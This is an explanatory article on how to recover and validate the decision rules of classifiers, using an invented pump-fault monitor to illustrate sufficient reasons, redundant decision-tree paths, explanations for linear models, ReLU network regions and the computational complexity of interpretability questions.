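# Reconstructing and Validating a Classifier's Decisions: When a Model Is Transparent Enough for People to Check

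## Classifiers, regions of input space and levels of transparency

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, physicists to pick rare particle collisions out of ordinary ones, and hospitals to flag patients at risk. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the function until its labels agree as closely as possible with the known correct labels of past cases. Because nobody writes the resulting rule down beforehand, anyone who wants to know it has to work backwards from the labels or the fitted function. This is called reconstruction or retro-engineering. Validation is the further task of judging whether the reconstructed rule is right for the job. How far people can take either task depends on the classifier's transparency, the degree to which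 a person can understand how it works from the model itself.

### A pump monitor

In an invented example, a factory pump has three sensors that measure temperature T in degrees Celsius, vibration V in millimetres per second and pressure P in bar. Once a minute, a monitor takes the three readings and returns "fault" or "normal". Each set of three readings is an event. T, V and P are the event's features, and "fault" and "normal" are the labels.

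The monitor is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests in which each answer determines the next test. It starts with V > 4 and branches like this:

- V ≤ 4
  - T > 80: fault
  - T ≤ 80: normal
- V > 4
  - T > 80: fault
  - T ≤ 80 and P > 6: fault
  - T ≤ 80 and P ≤ 6: normal

The input space is the set of all combinations of feature values that the monitor could receive. If T runs from 0 to 150 in whole degrees, V from 0 to 20 in tenths and P from 0 to 12 in tenths, there are about 3.67 million possible readings. The tree assigns a label to each, though no pump will ever produce most of them.

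A region is any part of this space defined by conditions on the features. Each of the tree's five leaves (its end points) corresponds to a region with a single label. "All readings with V > 4" is also a region, and it contains both labels.

The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and it does not coincide with the thresholds in the tree's tests. The first test has its threshold at V = 4, but a pump running at 90 degrees is labeled "fault" on both sides of it. Crossing V = 4 changes the label only when the pump is at or below 80 degrees and the pressure is above 6.

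### Recovery, fidelity and validation

An engineer who wants to rely on the monitor in some region needs to check whether she can recover the rule it follows there, whether the recovered rule gives the same labels as the monitor (which researchers call fidelity), and whether the rule is right for looking after pumps.

The region where V > 4, T ≤ 80 and P ≤ 6 describes a pump that vibrates strongly but runs cool at low pressure. Recovery takes a few seconds because the tree has a leaf for exactly this region, with the rule "always normal". Fidelity is perfect because the rule is read directly from the tree. Validation fails because the monitor labels every such reading normal, but the engineer knows that high vibration at low pressure can be a sign of cavitation. In cavitation, bubbles of vapour form when the pressure in a liquid drops too low, then collapse against the metal, which can wreck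 a pump.

Fidelity can also fail on its own, which is harder to notice. Suppose a colleague has only a log of 1,000 readings with the monitor's labels, and summarizes the monitor as "fault when T > 80 or V > 4". If ten of the readings fall in the cool, shaking, low-pressure region, the summary agrees with the monitor on the other 990, for a fidelity of 99%, but its fidelity inside the region is zero. The summary is also the safer rule there, because it would raise the alarm on a cavitating pump, but an engineer who validated it would be approving a different classifier from the one installed.

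Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a similar distinction for physics in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They use "interpretability" for understanding or approximating how a model gets from input to output, and "explainability" for mapping that understanding onto what the field already knows. They point out that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever value it uses for the gravitational constant. Similarly, the tree for the pump would be useless with a pressure threshold of 60 instead of 6, but just as easy to read.

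In Gambhir and colleagues' scheme, explainability comes second, because a person must identify some component or behaviour of the model before relating it to domain knowledge. Recovery and validation correspond loosely to these two steps, in that order. Relating a rule to known physics may reveal that the rule is wrong, as it does with cavitation. They leave open whether their definitions are good ones.

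In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023) require a trustworthy system to be valid, reliable and understandable. On their account, a model is valid and reliable if its predictions match observed outcomes and continue to do so on new data. Understandability is a separate requirement that neither guarantees validity and reliability nor follows from them.

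### Testing is not yet validating

Standards bodies also distinguish testing from validation. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, treats testing as one of many evaluation methods. A test is a specified, repeatable procedure for measuring a defined characteristic, such as the number of inputs in a dataset that get the expected answer. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the requirements of its intended use, so the evaluator has to know that use. If the pump monitor's specification reads "raise a fault above 80 degrees", the monitor passes verification even though the specification doesn't mention cavitation.

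The definition of validation in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, taken from the international quality management standard ISO 9000, requires objective evidence. The engineer's knowledge of cavitation is a good reason to doubt the rule, but opening up some pumps that have been running in the region would supply that evidence.

Developers usually offer accuracy on a test set as evidence instead. A test set is a collection of labelled events that they keep out of training. Accuracy is an average over events, so each region counts in proportion to the number of test events in it. If region r holds a share w_r of the test events and the classifier's accuracy there is a_r, overall accuracy is the sum of w_r × a_r over all regions.

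Let the 1,000 logged readings be the test set, with true labels from later inspections. Ten of them fall in the low-pressure region. Suppose four of the ten came from cavitating pumps, and the monitor misses all four but classifies every other reading correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6, or 99.6%, but its accuracy inside the region is only 60%. The region covers more than a fifth of all possible readings on the sensor ranges above. It has few test cases because pumps rarely run in those conditions, but the missed faults still matter to someone who bought the monitor for the days when they do.

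*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that the largest groups dominate an accuracy figure. It is about synthetic samples, which can match a population's mean while being wrong about every subgroup, provided the errors offset each other. A classifier's mistakes cannot offset each other in this way, but a large region can dilute them in the overall figure. This has happened in medical imaging, where *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had marked out in the data. The traits of such subsets included low prevalence, poor labels and subtle visual features.

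The obvious remedy is to report accuracy separately for each region. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends this and advises researchers to choose the subgroups beforehand, based on the decision at stake rather than the data. For the pump, that means choosing the low-pressure region because of cavitation, before looking at any scores.

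But the region then contains few readings. Suppose the monitor had labelled all ten correctly. At 95% confidence, its error rate in the region could still be as high as about 26%. To bring that bound down to 1%, the engineer would need about 300 readings from the region without a single error. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares clinical prediction models, reports the same problem. Statistical power fell sharply as the subgroups grew more specific. At very small sizes, the standard large-sample test was also poorly calibrated, so even a significant result needed support beyond its p-value.

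More data would fix that problem, but not the one in a well-known case that Lipton (2016) retells in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital used the model for triage, deciding whom to treat first, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their death rate. The rule is easy to state, matches the model, and would do well on any number of test cases drawn from the same records, but a doctor who is shown the rule can see that it is wrong for triage.

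Lipton sees this kind of mismatch, between test-set performance and the real consequences of using a model, as the common source of the demand for interpretability. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, go further and argue that interpretation could itself serve as evaluation because it can detect faulty mechanisms that benchmark scores miss, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The claim "Always normal when V > 4, T ≤ 80 and P ≤ 6" easily meets this condition, and a single reading from that region labelled "fault" would refute it.

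### Lipton's three levels of transparency

The pump tree was easy because it is tiny and its features have names that engineers use every day. Lipton distinguished several properties that such a model happens to combine, and most later surveys start from these distinctions.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The pump tree is simulatable because no reading needs more than three comparisons. A rule with a thousand conditions is too long to simulate, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of something well defined that no human can meaningfully process.

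Lipton noticed an ambiguity here that matters for reconstruction. A tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path that any one event takes. A fully branched tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves, yet each event passes only 20 tests. Someone could follow a single event through it in a few minutes, or look for a sufficient reason, a smallest set of feature values that fixes the event's label whatever the other values are, but understanding the whole tree is much harder.

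The type of model does not determine how transparent it is either. A neural network with a single unit might label a pump faulty when 0.05T + 0.4V + 0.2P exceeds 6. For a reading of T = 70, V = 5 and P = 3, the sum is 6.1, so the label is "fault", and anyone can check it by hand. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Similarly, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, count a single-unit network as simulatable but not a very long list of simple rules.

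A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as the test "T > 80" does. The same tree is no longer decomposable if its designers rename the features x1, x2 and x3 and discard the key. A person can still work out every label in seconds, so the tree remains simulatable in the literal sense, but she can no longer recognise cavitation in "x2 > 4 and x3 ≤ 6". Of the three levels, decomposability probably matters most for validation, because it lets engineers check the model against what they know.

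Barbiero and colleagues also require each concept to mean the same thing to the user as it does in the model, so names alone are not enough. An engineer who takes V for peak vibration when the sensor reports an average will misjudge every rule that contains V. Lipton warns that the weights in linear models look self-explanatory but can be fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

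Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians understand the shape of a linear model's error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. When Lipton wrote, deep learning's optimisation methods worked well in practice, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. An engineer can learn little from such a guarantee about the rule a classifier applies in a given region. The guarantee is more useful to a company that retrains its monitor every month and wants some assurance about the result.

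The renamed tree shows that a model can have one of these properties without another, but not everyone defines them as independent. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels as nested, with every simulatable model also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. On their account, a small tree has all three properties, a larger one is decomposable but not simulatable, and a very large one with complicated features has only algorithmic transparency. The nesting works because they redefine algorithmic transparency to cover a user's understanding of how the model gets from input to output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way. Joyce and colleagues reserve "transparency" for the inputs and the features derived from them, and call the rest "interpretability". Eight of the 15 original studies they surveyed on explainable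 AI in mental health did not define "explainable".

There is still no agreed measure of interpretability in 2026. Barbiero and colleagues describe it as an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable, and they propose a theory in which the answer depends on the user. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not score interpretability itself, because no metric is universally accepted. Instead, they counted nodes and terms, and limited their ordinary decision trees to a depth of six so that a person could simulate them. A tree of that depth can have 64 leaves. Finding out whether a given engineer can cope with that many requires experiments on people, and substitutes are unreliable. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models took the test in place of humans, and changing the protocol was enough to raise most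 of the scores.

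## Reading the rule for a region from a decision tree or linear model

A decision tree's complete rule consists of pieces, one per leaf. Putting them together takes four steps, which for the pump monitor a person can do on paper in a couple of minutes.

### From paths to a rule

First, find every leaf with the label of interest and trace it back to the root. The route between the root and a leaf is a path, and the pump tree has three paths that end in "fault". Second, write each path as a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold:

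- V ≤ 4 and T > 80
- V > 4 and T > 80
- V > 4 and T ≤ 80 and P > 6

The third step is to join the lines with "or". This already describes the monitor exactly, because every reading follows exactly one path. The fourth step is to simplify. The first two lines differ only in whether V is above 4, so they merge into "T > 80". We can drop "T ≤ 80" from the last line because any reading above 80 degrees is a fault anyway. The simplified rule is "fault if T > 80, or if V > 4 and P > 6", and every other reading is normal.

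The result matches the monitor on every possible reading, and getting it doesn't require a log of past labels. This depends on the tree being well formed. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, assume that every event matches exactly one path and that some event can reach each path, but they also found published exceptions. Some learning tools have produced trees with self-contradictory paths, which are easy to delete. Other trees have dead ends, where an event matches no branch and so has no label to reconstruct.

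You can get the rule for a region by replacing each condition that the region settles with its truth value. In the region V > 4, T ≤ 80, the condition "T > 80" is false and "V > 4" is true, so the rule simplifies to "fault if P > 6", which depends only on pressure. An engineer can check this short rule, and she will probably reject it because it ignores the risk of cavitation at low pressure.

Software can translate bigger models in the same way. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, write each path of a boosted-tree model as an implication, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree's output is 1". A boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees and takes the label from the sign of the total. The formula is still exact, but it is far harder to simplify than the formula for one tree.

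### What fixes the label of a single event

For the reading T = 90, V = 5, P = 3, the vibration is irrelevant, because at 90 degrees the monitor returns "fault" whatever V and P are. But the reading goes right at the root because V > 4, then reaches a "fault" leaf because T > 80. Someone who reads this path as an explanation will wrongly conclude that the pump is faulty because it is both shaking and hot.

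The idea of a sufficient reason makes this precise. Let κ be the classifier and v = (v₁, …, vₘ) an event with label c. A set X of features is sufficient for the label if

for every x in the input space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

X is a sufficient reason if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is sufficient. For the reading above, {T} is a sufficient reason. {V, T} is sufficient, but V is unnecessary, so it is not a sufficient reason. {V} is not sufficient, because a pump with V = 5, T = 70 and P = 3 is normal.

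A sufficient reason is "smallest" here if removing any feature would make it insufficient, even if another sufficient reason has fewer features. If the pressure in the example rises to 7, the event has two sufficient reasons, {T} and {V, P}, and both are minimal. The reason {V, P} is easy to overlook because P does not appear on the path that the event takes.

An operator should know both sufficient reasons, because cooling the pump to 70 degrees would not clear the alarm. Vibration and pressure together would keep it on, so she would have to change T and either V or P. In general, any set of changes that could flip the label must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues use this relation to get reasons from changes and changes from reasons. In a tree, the minimal sets of changes are easy to list because there is at most one for each path with a different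 label, but the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

### Removing redundant conditions

A short procedure strips a path down to a sufficient reason:

1. Free every feature that the path does not test, so that it may take any value.
2. Choose a feature on the path and free it as well.
3. Walk down the tree from the root. At a node that tests a free feature, follow every branch. At any other node, follow only the branches that agree with the path's conditions.
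4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different label, restore the feature's conditions. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Go back to step 2 until every feature on the path has had its turn.

For T = 90, V = 5, P = 3, pressure is free from the start. Freeing V allows both branches at the root, but both lead to "fault" when T > 80, so V stays free. Freeing T as well would make "normal" reachable, so the condition on T is restored. The output is "T > 80", which is true of every event on the path because it uses the path's condition rather than the single value 90.

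One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. A feature that was necessary while others were still fixed is therefore still necessary once they are free. The order of removal can change which reason the procedure finds. Starting from all three values of the reading T = 90, V = 5, P = 7, it finds {V, P} if it frees T first and {T} if it frees V first.

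On a small tree, it may be quicker to look for contradictions between paths. The pump tree has two paths to "normal". The path "V ≤ 4 and T ≤ 80" contradicts the hot, shaking path on V and T, while "V > 4 and T ≤ 80 and P ≤ 6" contradicts it only on T. A reason must include at least one contradicting feature for each normal path, otherwise an event that matches the reason could still be labelled "normal". {T} meets this requirement because both paths contradict the hot, shaking path on T.

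The walk visits each node at most once for each feature, so the running time grows no faster than the number of nodes times the number of features. This is polynomial time, which makes trees an easy case. But finding a reason with the fewest possible features is NP-hard, even for a tree.

A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every combination of values in the input space that matches it, including those no pump will ever produce. The reading T = 70, V = 5, P = 7 has the sufficient reason {V, P}, but V alone would be enough if engineers knew that this pump never vibrates above 4 at a pressure of 6 or less. Izza and colleagues encode the problem in a restricted form of logic, so users can add simple rules about impossible events without making the computation harder in principle.

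### How much longer paths are than reasons

In the pump tree, the surplus is one condition. It can be much larger, and a better learning algorithm would not always help. Izza and colleagues prove this with a simple function of m yes-or-no features, which gives the label 1 if at least one feature is "yes".

Suppose a panel with m alarms reports a fault when any alarm has tripped. Whichever alarm the tree tests first, "tripped" leads straight to a fault leaf, and "silent" leaves the same problem with m − 1 alarms. The tree must therefore be a chain, and its longest path to a fault has m conditions: the last alarm tested has tripped and all the others are silent. The one tripped alarm is a sufficient reason by itself, so with 20 alarms the path is 20 times as long as the reason. Because this holds for any order of tests, even the smallest possible tree has such a path.

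*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) had shown something similar with features grouped in pairs, where the label is 1 if both features in any pair are 1. With four features, standard learning tools built a tree whose path for the event (1, 0, 1, 1) tests all four, although the last two are enough to determine the label. Adding more pairs makes the path longer, but the reason still contains only two features.

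Such functions might be rare in practice, so the 2022 paper also checked real trees for redundant paths. A path counts as redundant if the procedure above can remove at least one of its features. The researchers used trees learned from 67 public datasets with two tools: Interpretable AI, a commercial package designed to produce readable trees and limited to a depth of six, and ITI, an older academic program. They also checked trees printed in textbooks and surveys, and trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two algorithms that search for a provably optimal small tree.

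| Trees | Share of paths that are redundant |
|---|---|
| Interpretable AI | 32.1% on average |
| ITI | 46.9% on average |
| 24 listed textbook and survey trees | 11% to 80% |
| OSDT and GOSDT | 55% to 75% |

Individual trees vary widely around these averages. Interpretable AI's tree for the "car" dataset has 22 paths, of which 86% are redundant, and the redundant paths cover 89% of the input space. Its tree for "pendigits" has 61 paths, none of them redundant. The coverage figures count all possible inputs rather than those that actually occur, so they do not measure how often a user will encounter a redundant path.

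A textbook decision tree predicts whether someone will read an online post. One of its paths predicts "reads" for a short follow-up post by a known author, but the tree also predicts "reads" for every short post that opens a new thread. So for a short post by a known author, it makes no difference whether the post is a follow-up. An optimal tree for tic-tac-toe has a path that tests five squares, but the values of two of them, top right and bottom right, are enough to determine the label.

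The gap between the length of a path and the size of its sufficient reasons is largest in deep trees. In a 48-level ITI tree for thyroid data, one path has a length of 40, while the sufficient reasons inside it have five or six features. Part of the difference may arise because ITI tends to test the same feature several times along a path. In another tree, a path of length ten contained 39 different sufficient reasons, each with two to four features, so whoever writes the software has to decide which to show.

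### Does this make trees uninterpretable?

Izza and colleagues recall in their 2020 paper that the statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability. In their later paper, they conclude that trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means that explanations are succinct.

But removing the redundancy takes little time. For Interpretable AI's trees, it took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds for training. For ITI's trees, it took 0.29 seconds, longer than the roughly 0.1 seconds for training. Izza and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the efficiency of computing rigorous explanations for decision trees justifies the informal idea that they are interpretable.

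Their results show that it is a mistake to treat a path as the explanation. A path with redundant conditions is still true, since every hot, shaking pump is labeled "fault". It misleads only readers who infer that each condition was necessary, but that inference is natural and can spoil validation. An engineer who sees "V > 4 and T > 80: fault" may wrongly object that the monitor ignores hot pumps that run smoothly. Izza and colleagues worry that superfluous conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

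The repair also makes a person depend on software, which running times do not measure. She can quickly follow a single event through a deep tree, but to find out which conditions on its path are superfluous, she has to know what happens on the other branches. Unlike with the pump tree, she needs the software for this, and she has to trust it or check its output by other means.

A tree without redundancy may still be unreadable. Suppose the alarm panel reported a fault when an odd number of its 20 alarms had tripped. Flipping any single alarm would change the label, so every path would have to test all 20 and no condition would be redundant. The tree would have more than a million leaves, and a reader would find the one-sentence rule much easier to understand.

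So the verdict on trees seems too strong, even if the measurements are sound. Anyone with the tree can compute its exact rule for an event or region. A person can also find the rule by reading the tree, if the tree is small enough and she knows to look beyond the path.

### The same questions for a linear model

Suppose the factory replaces the tree with a linear monitor that uses only two sensors. It computes the score s = 0.06T + 0.5V − 6 and reports a fault when s > 0. T still ranges from 0 to 150, and V from 0 to 20.

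A linear model's formula is the whole rule, so there are no paths to collect. But the formula does not show at a glance which features fix the label of a given event. At T = 110 the score is 0.6 + 0.5V, which is positive for every V because V cannot be negative, so temperature alone is a sufficient reason for the fault label. For any given T, the score is lowest at V = 0, where it is positive if 0.06T > 6, so T > 100 guarantees a fault label at any vibration. By the same reasoning, V > 12 guarantees one at any temperature.

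This works for any number of features. To test whether a set X is sufficient for "fault", keep the features in X at their values, push every other feature to whichever end of its range lowers the score, and see whether the score is still positive:

Σ(i in X) wᵢvᵢ + Σ(j not in X) min(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ) + b > 0

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, b is the constant term, and lⱼ and uⱼ are the ends of feature j's range. Deletion works as it does for a tree, except that this sum replaces the walk through the tree. For a reading of T = 70 and V = 5, the score is 0.7. Freeing V could lower it to −1.8 and freeing T could lower it to −3.5, so both features have to stay. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) runs the same test by giving the constraints to a linear programming solver once for each feature, which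 also takes polynomial time.

Whether temperature is sufficient depends on the input ranges. If a badly calibrated sensor could return V = −2, the score at T = 110 might fall to −0.4, and temperature would no longer be sufficient. Reasons computed from the ranges in a manual are not guaranteed to hold if the installed sensors can exceed those ranges.

The rule for a region can be read in much the same way. For V between 4 and 6, the linear model labels every pump above 66.7 degrees faulty and every pump at or below 50 degrees normal. Between those temperatures, the label depends on both readings, and the formula is the simplest description. In the tree, a few simple conditions always describe a region whose edges follow the thresholds. The linear model's boundary is a slanted line, along which more vibration offsets less heat, and no finite list of conditions on single features reproduces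 it exactly.

A sufficient reason guarantees the label but not the model's confidence in it, a limit that Chagas and colleagues address. A score s is commonly converted to a confidence with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A pump with T = 110 and V = 8 has a score of 4.6 and a confidence of 99%. Its sufficient reason, T = 110, also covers a pump with no vibration, which has a score of 0.6 and a confidence of about 65%. If the engineer wants a reason that guarantees at least 90%, she has to keep V as well. In experiments on boosted trees, Chagas and colleagues found that ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the event itself. Adding a confidence requirement made the reasons only modestly longer.

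### Widening values into ranges

"T = 70 and V = 5" is a correct sufficient reason for the linear monitor, but it describes a single point. The engineer would learn more from ranges, such as "T above 60 and V above 5". Researchers call this an inflated explanation. It gives each feature in a set a range that contains the event's own value, and every event inside all the ranges gets the same label. This gives the engineer a rule for a whole region, which is closer to what she needs for validation.

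A method from 2023 moves each end of a range outwards in small increments and checks the label at every step. Rocha Filho and colleagues point out that small increments take many checks, while large ones can overshoot the boundary and leave a range narrower than necessary. Their Onestep algorithm solves for the boundary directly. To find the upper end for a feature, it looks for the lowest value above the event's own at which the label could change, while features outside the reason can take any value. It sets the upper end just below that value, or at the end of the sensor's range if no such value exists. It finds the lower end the same way, searching downwards. The algorithm then moves to the next feature, keeping the ranges it has already found.

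For T = 70 and V = 5, raising either feature never changes the label, so only the lower bounds matter. With V held at 5, the temperature T can drop to about 58.3 before the label changes. Lowering T that far leaves no room to lower V, because at T = 58.3 any drop in V would flip the label. The resulting rule is "T above 58.3 and V at least 5".

Their second algorithm, Twostep, divides the available widening more evenly among the ranges. It first widens each range by only a fraction of what is possible, then makes a second pass and widens each as far as it can. With a fraction of one half, the rule for the pump's reading becomes "T above 61.3 and V above 4.7", with both thresholds rounded. Compared with Onestep's region, this one gains a pump at 75 degrees with a vibration of 4.8 but loses one at 60 degrees with a vibration of 6. Which region is more useful depends on the readings that occur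 in the factory.

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the algorithms on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and small neural networks. They trained the models on a quarter of each dataset and explained the remaining events. The table shows the average number of events in the dataset that fell inside an explanation, with Twostep's fraction set to a quarter.

| Dataset | Features | Events | Linear: Onestep | Linear: Twostep | Network: Onestep | Network: Twostep |
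|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 4 | 748 | 519.9 | 520.9 | 149.6 | 157.8 |
| Banknote | 4 | 1,372 | 36.0 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 768 | 12.1 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 72.6% comes from the neural network on Glass, where the average explanation grew from 1.46 events to 2.52. The linear classifier did much better on that dataset, but it had to separate only two classes, while the network had to separate six. The regions for Blood Transfusion may be huge because the linear model gives nearly every event the same label.

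Speed was rarely a problem. Explanations for the linear models took at most 0.15 seconds on average. The slowest case was the network for Ionosphere, which took about two seconds with Onestep and up to five with Twostep.

Some of the results are easy to check against medical knowledge. For one patient in the Pima data, Onestep reduced eight features to two. The linear classifier predicts diabetes whenever glucose is between 189 and 199 and body mass index is between 35.7 and 67.1. A doctor can judge that statement without knowing anything about the classifier. An explanation from the wine data is harder to check because its range for one chemical runs from 0.34 to 0.34.

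Explanations that give a range for each feature cover a rapidly shrinking share of the space as the number of features grows. With ten features, a region that includes half of each feature's range contains only about a thousandth of the space. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the average explanation covered between one and just over two events, including the one it started from. An engineer who wanted the rule for a whole region of such a model would have to collect a great many of these explanations and then check whether they left gaps.

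## How hard it is to recover the rule from different kinds of model

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute its label for any event. The rule behind the labels can still be impractical to recover, because the weights may encode it as an enormous number of separate cases. For many questions about those cases, no known method is always fast.

### How a network divides the input space

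Suppose the factory fits two thermometers to the same bearing and trains a small network to notice when their readings, x1 and x2, disagree. It returns "fault" when

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) > 1

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The sum ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) therefore equals x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and x2 − x1 when x2 is larger, because the other term is zero. This is |x1 − x2|, so the rule is |x1 − x2| > 1, or "fault if the thermometers differ by more than one degree".

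The same case-by-case derivation works for any ReLU network. Each unit has a hinge, the line where its input is zero. The unit is active on one side of the hinge and outputs zero on the other. Once you know which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula like those in the previous section. The hinges therefore cut the input space into pieces, each with its own formula. The two units above share the hinge x1 = x2, which gives two pieces. If their hinges crossed, there would be four.

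For a network with d features and one hidden layer of n units, the number of pieces is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) traces this formula to work from 2013, which applied a theorem about how many regions a set of planes can cut out of a space. With 10 units and 2 features the maximum is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, which a patient engineer could work through in an afternoon. With 100 units and 10 features it is about 1.9 × 10^13. At one piece per second, she would need more than 600,000 years.

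According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a network with one hidden layer reaches the maximum number of pieces if its hinges are in general position, which excludes coincidences like the one in the thermometer network. In deeper networks, each further layer can cut the existing pieces again. A particular trained network may have far fewer pieces, but counting them is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method exists for counting them in networks with one hidden layer.

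A large number of pieces rules out reading the network piece by piece, but it doesn't mean the rule is complicated. A network could have trillions of pieces and still label every event "normal".

### Are neural networks decision trees?

The thermometer network is easy to redraw as a tree that first tests whether x1 > x2 and then, on each branch, whether the difference exceeds 1. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, argues that neural networks in general have exact tree equivalents and that this makes them interpretable. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof of the equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks. Each path in the tree determines which units are active, and its leaf holds the linear formula that applies in that case.

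So the equivalence is real, but these trees differ from the pump tree in what they test. For the panel that reports a fault when an odd number of its 20 alarms have tripped, a tree that tests one alarm at a time needs over a million leaves, but a network needs only 20 hidden units. If s is the number of tripped alarms, the sum

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 19)

is 1 whenever s is odd and 0 whenever s is even. A tree that can test s directly, instead of single alarms, needs just 21 leaves. Researchers call a tree that tests weighted sums of features "oblique", and the equivalence result relies on tests of this kind.

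Here s has an obvious meaning, but in a trained network the sums usually mix many features with arbitrary-looking weights. An engineer can check "V > 4" against what she knows about cavitation more easily than she can check "0.31T − 1.7V + 0.08P > 2.2".

Oblique trees can also become too large for a person to read. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons are enough to encode an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, so 30 neurons can encode more than a billion. The paper presents this as an advantage because it allows a compact network to train a huge tree, but a person can't read through a tree of that size. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* lists finding and storing all the pieces as a challenge, and Aytekin reports computational advantages only for small networks. The statement "neural networks are decision trees" is correct about which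 functions the two can represent, but this doesn't make a large network easier to read.

### Three questions about a model

An engineer might still be able to answer their questions without listing the pieces. Complexity theory can help determine whether such a shortcut exists, because its results apply to every possible method.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one may take very long. coNP contains those where a computer can quickly check a counterexample, which shows that the answer is "no". #P contains problems of counting solutions. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Theorists strongly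 believe that no polynomial-time method exists for problems that are complete for NP, coNP or #P, and the results below assume this.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare types of model. They imagine a journal that lets a classifier reject papers. A rejected author could ask three things:

- What is the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted? Perhaps she only had to improve the motivation and delete two formulas.
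- Which few features were enough for the rejection, whatever the rest of the paper was like? This is a sufficient reason, for example that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font below 11 points.
- Of all possible papers that share certain features with hers, how many does the system accept? It might be one in 20 of those that don't cite the journal.

"Smallest" here means the fewest features, which is a stricter requirement than in the previous section. All features are yes-or-no. The table also includes a simpler task, checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

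| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the label | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Sufficient reason with the fewest features | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions with a given label | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

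Decision diagrams generalise trees by allowing branches to merge again. Σ₂ᵖ is a complexity class that contains both NP and coNP. Even when the right set of features is given, confirming it for a network is coNP-complete.

The table mostly matches the usual ranking, in which trees and linear models are easier to read than networks, but it gives no consistent order between trees and linear models. In a linear model, each feature adds a known amount to the score, so you can rank the features by how strongly they support the label. Flipping features in that order until the label changes gives the smallest change, and keeping them in that order until they guarantee the label gives the shortest reason. A tree has no such ranking because a feature's importance depends on the branch, and a search for the shortest reason may have to go through exponentially many sets of features.

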